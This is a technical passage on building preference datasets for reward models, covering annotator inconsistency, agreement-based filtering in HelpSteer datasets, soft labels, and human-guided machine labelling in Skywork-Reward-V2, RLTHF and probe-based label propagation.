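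People don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They repeated 73.9% of their choices where they had first called one answer much better, but only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If a person errs independently each time with probability f, they repeat a choice with probability (1 − f)² + f², so the error rates would be about 15% and 29%. These estimates rest on only 75 judgements, and some participants may have changed their minds rather than made mistakes.

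This invented example shows the effect on selection. Suppose a scoring model assigns a probability of 55% to its predicted order for a close pair, 75% for a moderate one and 97% for a pair that is far apart. The table gives the information in one label, in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

| Pair | Scoring model's confidence | Information if labels are always right | Assumed flip rate | Information with mistakes |
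|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 55% | 0.99 | 30% | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 75% | 0.81 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Far apart | 97% | 0.19 | 5% | 0.11 |

The close pair is the best choice if labels are perfect, but with realistic mistakes the moderate pair is worth more than twice as much. The close pair would be the best choice again if annotators' flip rate on it fell below about 19%, so a narrower gap makes more sense with expert annotators than with crowdworkers. A simulated annotator can also be much less accurate than the table assumes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets the chance of a correct label to σ(β × gap), where β represents the annotator's care. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.2, 45% of labels are wrong, and a label on the close pair carries less than 0.01 bits.

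The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, but ranking two answers wrongly does little damage if they are almost equal. The most valuable close pairs are those where the scoring model gives both answers similar scores although one is clearly better, such as two proofs where one has an error that a mathematician would spot at once. The flip rate for these pairs may be low, and a filter based on score gaps alone can't distinguish them from true ties.

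### Blind spots of the scoring model

People can correct a scoring model's mistakes only on the pairs they see. Suppose two answers about a drug are almost identical, but one misplaces the decimal point in the dose. If the scoring model gives both the same score, a filter that drops ties removes the pair, and the new reward model gets no label that would teach it the difference.

Dropping pairs with large score gaps causes a different problem, because it also discards the scoring model's largest errors. A model that overrates length may score a long, wrong answer far above a short, correct one, and the filter then removes the pair as too easy. If the model ranks 95% of large-gap pairs correctly, discarding 10,000 of them loses 500 that it ranks confidently but wrongly. Human labels for those 500 would be especially useful, since the training loss makes its largest corrections where a label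 contradicts a confident score.

Scoring models can be poor at predicting what people prefer. On pairs where users had a clear preference, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that a language-model judge predicted their choice 59.6% of the time and ready-made reward models 58.8% on average. A small model trained on users' judgements reached 72.8%. The automatic judges also favoured answers that used stored personal facts far more often than users did. The study filtered pairs by asking a language model how much the answers differed in substance, which is probably safer than asking which one people would prefer. But the results therefore describe pairs with large differences rather than ordinary queries.

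Adding a second scoring model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Less is More* found a strong correlation between the implicit gaps from two Llama models of different sizes, but only a weak one between implicit gaps and those from an external reward model. Models from the same family are therefore likely to make similar mistakes. Asghari and colleagues' 100 networks may have the same problem, because they all take the internal state of one language model as input and their disagreement can't reflect a difference which that state doesn't encode.

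The number of useful pairs lost also depends on how developers combine the scores. Suppose three scoring models each independently miss 20% of real differences. A filter that drops a pair if any model finds no difference would lose 49% of the useful pairs, while one that drops a pair only if all three find none would lose 0.8%. In practice the models' mistakes would overlap, so the second filter would lose more than 0.8%. It would also send more true ties to people.

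The most direct remedy is to send a random sample of the dropped pairs to annotators anyway. If a filter drops 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, labelling 300 of the dropped ones adds 7.5% to the annotators' work. If they find a clear difference in 60 of the 300, then about 1,200 of the dropped pairs were probably useful, with a 95% range of roughly 930 to 1,470, and the developer should loosen the filter. If they find none, probably less than 1% of the dropped pairs were useful.

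The sampled pairs also make testing fairer, because a reward model tested only on pairs that passed the filter may look better than it is. Such a test leaves out the pairs that the scoring model got wrong. To estimate accuracy on all 10,000 pairs, the developer can give each of the 300 sampled pairs a weight of 20, since each represents 20 pairs that the filter removed. Once people have found some of the scoring model's mistakes, the developer can search the discarded material for similar pairs.

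## Repeated human labels and filtering by agreement

A developer can't tell from a single label whether it is right. If several people judge the same pair, disagreement is a sign that some of the labels may be wrong, and the developer can ask for more labels, discard the outliers or drop the pair. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a practical example, because NVIDIA published the rules it used and the level of agreement at successive steps.

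### The HelpSteer rules

*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 US contractors, and one person rated each answer. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 annotators and had at least three rate each answer, because early trials had convinced the team that noisy labels would impair the reward model. The annotators scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. They saw two answers per prompt instead of four, which made the task less tiring, and rated them one after the other so that the scores would reflect the difference.

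If the three helpfulness scores for a sample differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. Giving every sample five annotators would have taken 47% more ratings.

Adaptive labelling of this kind can save work without changing any result. When annotators choose between two answers and the first three agree, two more votes can't overturn the majority. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, the first three agree on 52% of pairs, and the average number of labels per pair falls from five to about four.

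The HelpSteer2 team then kept the three annotations that agreed most closely. The vendor, Scale AI, had at least two people review each annotation and removed the work of annotators whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the samples where the helpfulness scores for either answer still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total, which left 10,681 pairs of answers.

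About half of all annotations were gone by then. The rules about outliers and large differences seem to account for less than half of that loss. With an average of 3.41 annotations each, 100 samples would have 341 annotations. Keeping three for each of 90 samples would leave 270, a loss of 21%. The vendor's quality checks probably account for most of the remaining loss.

While rating the answers, the annotators also compared them directly, on the scale from −3 to 3, with no zero, that HelpSteer3-Preference later used. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these comparisons after two filters. The first took the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if they spanned more than 2 points. The second averaged those three labels, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the pair if the result was zero. The first row of the table is the paper's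 own example, and the second and third rows add an invented fifth annotator to it.

| Labels | Three closest | Span | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | Dropped |
| −3, −2, −1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 | 2 | −2 | Kept, first answer better |
| −3, −1, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept, second answer better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.3, rounded to 0 | Dropped |

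With four labels, this pair is too controversial to use. A fifth label can turn it into a clear preference for either answer, and the combined score then doesn't show that two people preferred the other answer.

The span filter removed about 10% of the tasks and left 9,125 pairs. The zero filter removed 22% of those, leaving 7,118, or about 70% of the human-labelled tasks.

Wang and colleagues scaled up the same procedure to over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to label the 40,476 pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. The team also dropped a pair if even one annotator said that neither answer was valid, whereas the earlier project had discarded only that annotator's vote.

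### How much of the agreement comes from selection

Agreement in HelpSteer2 rose at both stages for which the paper reports it. The table shows the weighted kappa for each attribute at the start and the end, and the gain from each stage.

| Attribute | Kappa of early labels | Added by changes during collection | Added by the final filter | Final kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
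| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

The last increase for helpfulness, from 0.706 to 0.791, came entirely from removing the samples with the largest disagreements, not from more careful judging.

The earlier rise has several causes, and Wang and colleagues report only their combined effect. They clarified the guidelines during collection, for example on how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, which probably made annotators judge more consistently. Removing unreliable annotators also improves the data if they were careless, but it raises agreement even if they only had unusual tastes. Keeping the closest three of five annotations raises agreement regardless of quality.

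The other attributes suggest that part of the early rise was real. Verbosity scores had almost no correlation with helpfulness scores (0.06), so choosing annotations for their agreement on helpfulness should barely raise agreement on verbosity. The final filter, which used helpfulness, raised the kappa for verbosity by only 0.012, while the changes during collection raised it by 0.194. If the team also used helpfulness to pick the three closest annotations, most of the 0.194 gain must have come from better guidelines, reviews and the removal of annotators.

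Keeping only the closest labels inflates measured agreement, which is easiest to see when there are only two options. At least three of any five labels will then match, so a team that kept the three closest would report perfect agreement even if people had chosen at random.

The longer scale in HelpSteer2-Preference offers little more protection. When a pair has five labels, at least three are on the same side of zero, and three labels on the same side never span more than 2 points, so the span filter can't remove the pair. If people picked at random from the six options, 28% of pairs with three labels and 67% of pairs with four would also pass.

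The two filters guarantee that the labels kept for each of the 7,118 pairs all favor the same answer. The only mixed sets that pass the span filter consist of −1s and 1s, and the zero filter removes them because they average to zero. The remaining labels for a pair can differ only in the strength of the preference.

Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after the span filter and 0.878 after the zero filter. Wang and colleagues take the last figure as a sign of good reliability. But three people choosing at random would reach about 0.86 after the same two filters. Two random labels differ by 9.33 squared points on average, while two labels from the same surviving pair differ by 1.33, and 1 − 1.33/9.33 is 0.86. (If −1 and 1 count as one step apart instead of two, the result is 0.77.)

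The annotators were not choosing at random, or the raw kappa would have been near zero. The survival rate is also good evidence of this, because only a quarter of pairs with three random labels would pass both filters. These two numbers are better measures of annotator reliability than the kappa of the filtered data, which mostly reflects the filter.

Kappa also depends on how widely annotators spread their scores. In HelpSteer3-Preference it was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and about 0.895 for the others. The multilingual annotators worked for a different vendor and gave more cautious scores, with a standard deviation of 1.70, against 2.04 for the general pairs. A narrower range of scores makes chance agreement more likely, which lowers kappa. The estimated average squared difference between two annotators, based on the kappas and standard deviations, was about 0.83 for the multilingual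 pairs and 0.87 for the general ones, so annotators disagreed by about the same amount in both groups.

Even a real increase in agreement may not bring the labels closer to what users want. The guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. Such a rule makes annotators agree more often on near-ties, and the reward model then learns the rule as if it were a preference.

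### Calibration rounds and hidden test pairs

Cheng, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, collected preference pairs of AI-generated videos using a procedure that makes agreement easier to interpret. Five professional annotators independently rated the same 200 pairs, then met to discuss their disagreements and settle on a common standard. They repeated this until their agreement stopped changing.

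During the main work, Cheng and colleagues measured agreement on a random sample of 1,000 pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.68, with a margin of error of 0.03. This is lower than the HelpSteer figures, but the random sample was not chosen for agreement, so it better reflects how well the annotators agreed in general. The two projects' numbers can't be compared directly, because Cheng and colleagues classified pairs as a win, a loss or a tie, while HelpSteer's weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

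A small team that discusses its labeling disagreements can learn to agree on almost any standard. High agreement then means that the five members apply the same rules, but viewers outside the team might still choose differently.

Cheng and colleagues also mixed in hidden test pairs, which made up 5% of the work, and discarded all data from anyone who failed them. Such tests quickly catch an annotator who always guesses but take longer to catch one who is occasionally careless. Suppose an annotator choosing between two answers guesses on every tenth pair and judges the rest correctly. They will get one hidden pair in 20 wrong on average, so it takes about 59 hidden pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. With hidden tests at 5% of the work, that means nearly 1,200 pairs in total.

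Hiding pairs at a 5% rate suits a team of five with tens of thousands of pairs to label. The released HelpSteer3-Preference data contain an average of about 19 judgements per annotator, so at that rate a typical annotator would see only one hidden pair. Projects with large crowds therefore rely more on entry tests and on having several people judge each pair.

### People who contradict themselves

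Filtering by agreement assumes that a label which differs from the others is probably wrong. That is reasonable if people share a preference and sometimes make mistakes. It is less reasonable if they want different things. Agreement between people can't separate these cases, as two invented groups show:

| | Everyone prefers the short answer, but each choice is wrong 20% of the time | Nobody makes mistakes, but 20% of people prefer the long answer |
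|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 68% | 68% |
| The same person repeats their choice | 68% | 100% |

Asking the same person again does separate them. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall after three days, which would fit an error rate of about 20% per judgement. The true error rate may be lower, because answering "about the same" the second time counted as a change. Still, participants were judging answers to their own questions, so one might expect their preferences to be firm.

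Raters also contradict themselves in larger datasets. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of AI answers rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries. They found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

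The researchers sorted the 44 inconsistent cases with identical texts by their likely cause. They judged that in 25 cases, including the greeting, the person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. In 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot and weighed things differently each time. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misunderstandings of the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view.

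The problem is probably smaller for preference pairs than these results suggest. A rating out of 100 has no fixed reference point, so a person can be more generous on one day than on another. In a direct comparison, that shift would affect both answers and cancel out. The researchers also inferred the causes, and they chose the 44 cases because the ratings conflicted.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who passed attention checks still contradicted themselves, and that age, politics and personality could not be used to predict who would be inconsistent. A developer who wants to measure inconsistency has to show people some pairs twice. If repeats make up 2% of the task, they add little work, and the developer can use them to estimate how much disagreement to expect even between people who want the same thing.

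### Differences in taste and values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the pairs that HelpSteer2 had dropped. They obtained all the original annotations, which brought the dataset back to about 12,000 pairs. Weighted kappa for the preferences was 0.389. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 24% of pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. In MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, the figure was 39%.

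The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and looked for reasons. A pair could have several.

| Likely reason for the disagreement | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 44% | 38% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% | 20% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% | 14% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 22% | 20% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 22% | 14% |
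| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 0% | 20% |
| How to handle a safety concern | 0% | 16% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduced itself as a server in ordinary sentences, and the other displayed the server's command prompt. Both answers follow sensible readings of the request, and adding a third or fifth annotator would not reveal which one the user meant.

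Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference and not mistakes, but their evidence does not establish this. When people disagree about two answers that differ in length, length is a plausible reason, but the same people might choose differently a week later. If three annotators had the same tastes but each made mistakes 20% of the time, they would disagree on 48% of pairs, more than the share of disputed pairs in either dataset. Asking the same people to judge these pairs again would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

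Some disagreement may also come from different readings of the instructions. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could be consistent, so repeated judgements would not reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer guidelines would resolve this kind of disagreement, but not a real difference in values.

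Questions about history and culture can have several good answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia including Sabah and Sarawak dates from 1963. The researchers recruited 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 questions where a person's background might affect their judgment. Three people marked each of three answers per question as acceptable or not. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, so a method that keeps only the winner would discard at least one of them.

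That 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show people accepting the losing answers on coherent local or practical grounds. The study also measured whether answers were acceptable, and people can accept two answers while clearly preferring one.

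### What filtering does to minority views

If a disagreement reflects stable differences between annotators, filtering by agreement shrinks the minority's share of the data far below its share of the population. For example, if 20% of annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the rest prefer shorter ones, and each pair goes to a random selection of annotators, far fewer than 20% of the labels left after filtering will favor the longer answer.

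| Rule | Share of kept pairs that favour the longer answer |
|---|---|
| One label per pair | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10% |
| Majority of five | 6% |
| Three labels, unanimous pairs only | 1.5% |

A reward model trained on single labels could learn that a fifth of people prefer longer answers. The strictest filter, which keeps only pairs whose labels all agree, would remove almost all the labels showing that preference. For pairs with three labels, the two filters in HelpSteer2-Preference have the same effect, since all the labels on each remaining pair favor the same response.

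The same table can support filtering if the 20% are mistakes and everybody really prefers the shorter answer. In that case, the strictest rule cuts the flip rate from 20% to 1.5%. Because the arithmetic is the same either way, a developer has to know whether the disagreement comes from mistakes or from real differences in preference before choosing a filter.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the resulting labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave harm ratings averaging 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

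The researchers treat consistency as a sign of a real preference, but it can also reflect how a person uses the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 will be very consistent, while someone who makes finer distinctions uses the middle of the scale and has more room to vary. A consistency filter may therefore favour people with extreme views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

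### Dropping, keeping or down-weighting disputed pairs

The most direct evidence for dropping disputed pairs comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, where restoring filtered data lowered the reward model's RewardBench score. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs with a large span between labels. The reward model scored 93.7 with both filters, 92.7 when they put the dropped pairs back, and 92.3 when they also used all the labels for each pair.

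However, the differences are small, and the team chose the best version of each model by its RewardBench score, so every figure partly reflects luck. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, less than half a percent of the data, the score changed by 0.4 points, as much as the difference between 92.7 and 92.3. RewardBench also has a single correct choice for each item, so a reward model that reflected none of a minority's preferences would lose no points for it.

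Training on disputed pairs can also make a reward model rely on superficial features such as text format, as happened in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Contradictory labels about content may cancel out, which would give more influence to features that have little to do with content. To address this, the researchers recorded what each comparison was about, so that a label favouring brevity would not seem to contradict one favouring detail. This keeps more of the data than dropping the pairs, but it requires writing a description for each comparison.

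Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every label did not clearly raise or lower a reward model's accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices with 68.3% accuracy, and one trained on all labels reached 67.8%. On MultiPref, the figures were 66.3% and 64.8%. With 500 test pairs from each dataset, the sampling error is about two points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

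A common way to keep disputed pairs is to train on soft labels, which record the share of people who preferred each answer. If a share *q* preferred answer A, the loss for the pair becomes

loss = −q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when the model predicts that a share *q* of people will prefer A. The ideal gap between the scores is 0.41 for a vote of three to two and 1.39 for four to one. With majority labels, both votes would count as certain, and training would keep pushing the scores apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on soft labels from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, MultiPref and a fourth dataset.

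Even with soft labels, a gap of zero can mean either that everyone finds the answers equally good or that half strongly prefer one and half the other. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary reward models were slightly worse than chance at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, even when trained on all the labels.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict an average score and a variance for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. If the difference has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will, while 31% will strongly prefer the first answer and another 31% the second.

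This model was as accurate as the ordinary ones and somewhat better at identifying disputed pairs. Given one disputed and one agreed pair from HelpSteer2, it identified the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 48% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. A variant that predicted the full distribution of scores reached 65%. That is useful for choosing which pairs need extra labels, but too unreliable to replace those labels.

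*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labeling errors and models the remaining disagreement. It treats any label that contradicts the order of the chosen and rejected answers as an error, so it keeps disagreement about how good an answer is but not about which answer is better. For example, if two annotators disagree about whether the worse answer is "normal" or "bad", the model learns from both, but the method discards the label of an annotator who prefers that answer, even if that is a real preference and not a mistake.

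Down-weighting is a compromise that needs no new kind of reward model. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the combined preference, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. People make more mistakes on slight preferences, so the weighting reduces the influence of the labels most likely to be wrong. The weighting raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 in one setup and from 92.7 to 93.7 in another, about the same gain as from removing the pairs with a large span. The pairs had already passed both filters, so the experiment doesn't show whether down-weighting could replace filtering.

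Whichever method developers choose, they should keep the individual labels. Zhang and colleagues could study HelpSteer2's disagreements only because its makers still had the annotations that the original release left out. Without the individual labels, nobody can tell whether a combined score of 2 came from three people who all chose 2 or from the five in the worked example, who split three to two.

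## Using a small set of human labels to guide machine labelling

HelpSteer3-Preference had three to five people judge every pair, so even 6,400 annotators produced only about 40,000 pairs. Some newer pipelines try to get both quality and volume by having people carefully check a small share of the data, then using their labels to guide models that label the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* calls the human-verified labels gold and the model-produced ones silver.

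The company Skywork AI released this paper in July 2025 and presented it at the 2026 ICLR conference as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Its dataset, SynPref-40M, has 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. The pairs already had labels, so the pipeline checks and corrects those instead of collecting new comparisons. The team tried generating new answers but could not afford to do it at this scale.

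### Eight rounds with people

The team started with 80,000 pairs from an older Skywork dataset, put just under a million through eight rounds of Stage 1, and left the rest for Stage 2, which was automatic. Before people judged a pair, language models described it with five attributes: the type of task, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, what users would want from an answer, and a guideline for judging the pair. For a question about a drug, the guideline might be to check the dose first. In a sample of 500 pairs, people agreed with the models' task type 96% of the time and with their judgment of objectivity 87% of the time.

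Fewer than 20 annotators then decided which answer was better. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult other language models but had to make the final decision themselves. They also corrected the attributes and discarded pairs with no clear preference. According to the paper, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months would give a total closer to 100,000.

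Each round has three steps:

1. The team trains a reward model on the silver pairs and tests it on the gold pairs.
2. A search of the unverified pool finds pairs that resemble the gold pairs on which the reward model did badly.
3. Several language models label the new pairs. Their prompts include up to eight similar gold pairs with the human labels. Each model answers several times, and the pipeline combines the answers first within each model and then across models.

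The number of similar pairs to retrieve, *k*, depends on *p*, the probability that the reward model gives to the human label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

| Probability of the human label, p | Pairs retrieved, k |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.51 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 |

Suppose the reward model ranks 800 of 1,000 gold pairs correctly, each with p = 0.9, and gets the other 200 wrong. The correct pairs bring in 800 new pairs and the errors bring in 1,600, so two thirds of the new pairs resemble ones the reward model got wrong.

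The search compares prompts and attributes, not answers. This works well when the reward model is weak in one subject, such as tax law. But a reward model that overrates long answers will do so in every subject, and the search can target this error only if the attributes mention length.

### Filtering the other 39 million pairs

Stage 2 involves no human labelling and uses the best reward model from Stage 1 and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. One filter keeps a pair if the best reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Language models judge the remaining pairs again, with gold examples in their prompts. Another filter keeps a pair if its label agrees with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without needing attributes or new labels.

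The pipeline kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs (65%). A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A version also trained on pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with their labels reversed, scored 88.6.

The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four tests of answer quality when the team trained it against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model. It averaged 31.6 when trained against the team's older reward model of the same size, and 34.4 when trained against an older one with 27 billion parameters.

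### How much the human labels contributed

The team tested the pipeline's components only in the first round of Stage 1, because each round builds on the last and the annotation intervals were long. The starting reward model averaged 71.0. Filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, while having people filter them added 2.3. Including similar gold pairs in the language models' prompts added another 0.9 points.

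A further test varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the attributes and guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgement could be chance. The three groups of annotators had different pairs, and reward models trained on those pairs before the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained by such differences. Most of it came from giving people guidelines and tools, and many of the tools were language models. The test is therefore better evidence for careful checking than for unaided human judgement.

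One round is too short to show whether model-only filtering catches up later, so the team also ran a version without human examples through all eight rounds:

| Training data after eight rounds | With human guidance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed the filter | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 83.0 | 74.5 |

All the collected pairs with their original labels gave 72.2, so model-only filtering helped a little. The reversed pairs are more informative, because reversing a label improves the data only if the label was wrong. They added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. The version without human examples still used the pairs and reward models that the main pipeline had produced using gold labels, so a fully automatic pipeline might have done worse.

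Model-only filtering might do much better with today's language models. The early judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and the team replaced the weaker ones during the project. All the judges combined averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished reward model. The 0.1-point gain from model-only filtering came from the first-round judges, so it would be a poor guide for a developer choosing judges in late 2026.

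When the team added another 12 million unchecked pairs with their original labels, the reward model did no better than the one trained on the starting data.

In a training run on an earlier mixture of 16 million curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model overtook the best previous open model after about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture. This was an early point in one long run. The result shows how few good labels a reward model needs, but the 290,000 pairs were sampled from a pool that had been through the whole pipeline, so a project that only labelled 290,000 pairs might not match it.

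### Sending each pair to a person or a model

In the Skywork pipeline, people label some pairs and their labels influence all the others. A simpler division of labour is routing, where a rule or a model decides for each pair whether a person should judge it. Routing saves work if people beat models by a wide margin on some pairs and a narrow one on others. The Skywork team relabelled its gold pairs in several ways and measured how often the results matched the original gold labels:

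| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

People matched the gold labels more often than the models did, by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, three quarters of them objective, and enough money for 2,500 human labels. Models alone would match the gold labels on 72.0% of the pairs. Having people label a random 2,500 would raise this to 73.9%, while having them label the 2,500 subjective pairs would raise it to 75.3%.

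The Skywork team did the opposite and gave its annotators objective, uncontroversial pairs first, because many of the other pairs had no clear winner. A router that sends people the pairs models do worst on may also send them the pairs people agree on least. The last row of the table suggests another reason to be cautious about routing, since guided models matched the gold labels more often than people without tools did, even on subjective pairs. However, the people who made the gold labels had used language models as tools, which favours methods that also use them.

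Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the machine labels that people should correct. They label every pair with GPT-4o, train a reward model on those labels, and sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. If most labels are right, the reward model learns the common pattern, and wrong labels tend to rank lowest.

Suppose the sorted scores bend sharply at a gap of 3. The method accepts GPT-4o's labels for pairs above 3. The reward model disagrees just as strongly with the labels below −3, so the method reverses them without human review. People label pairs from −3 upwards. The next reward model trains on the accepted labels and the human labels, with each human label counted four times. The method leaves out a broad band of doubtful pairs at first and a narrower one in later rounds.

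In each round, people judge about 1% of the dataset. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the pairs. On a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. The weighting and the omitted band were essential. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from the labels of the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds produced the following accuracy:

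| Version | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% |
| Human labels, without extra weight or omitted pairs | 75.8% |
| Full method | 87.7% |

A few thousand corrections made almost no difference while the wrong machine labels stayed in the training data and outnumbered them.

Xu and colleagues simulated the human corrections in these experiments, though. They trained a reward model on all the existing human labels and reversed the labels it contradicted, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct, both when simulating corrections and when measuring accuracy.

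This makes the task easier in two ways. A reward model had already removed the labels hardest for such a model to learn, and the simulated annotators never erred on difficult pairs, where real people make the most mistakes. The reversal also used every human label in the dataset, so the 6% to 7% figure leaves out most of the human work behind the experiment.

The reversed labels were more useful for training than the originals. On HH-RLHF, a language model trained on them with DPO beat its starting version 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels and 58.1% for one trained on labels from the full RLTHF method. Targeting errors is promising, but it would probably save less human labelling with real annotators.

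### Stretching 500 labels with a probe

People can also supply a few hundred labels once and leave the rest to a model. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, do this with a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The probe learns from 500 labelled pairs in under a minute and then labels 50,000 others.

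The probe often mislabels pairs. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3, it was right on 57.7% of HH-RLHF pairs, 62.1% of UltraFeedback pairs and 75.3% of Nectar pairs. HH-RLHF annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time, so a probe could not have scored much higher on that dataset.

Whether 50,000 poor labels are worth more than 500 good ones depends on how many good ones a developer could get instead. Galatolo and Beloucif trained five language models on HH-RLHF with DPO and compared their answers, with another language model as the judge:

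- Against training directly on 500 human labels, the probe's 50,000 labels won for four of the five models, though for one of them the margin was only 0.4 points.
- Against 1,000 human labels, they again won for four of the five.
- Against 2,500 human labels, they lost for all five.

With the probe, 500 labels were therefore as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 without it. That could help a small language community or a specialised profession, where it may only be possible to collect a few hundred labels, but it matters less for a company that can buy 5,000.

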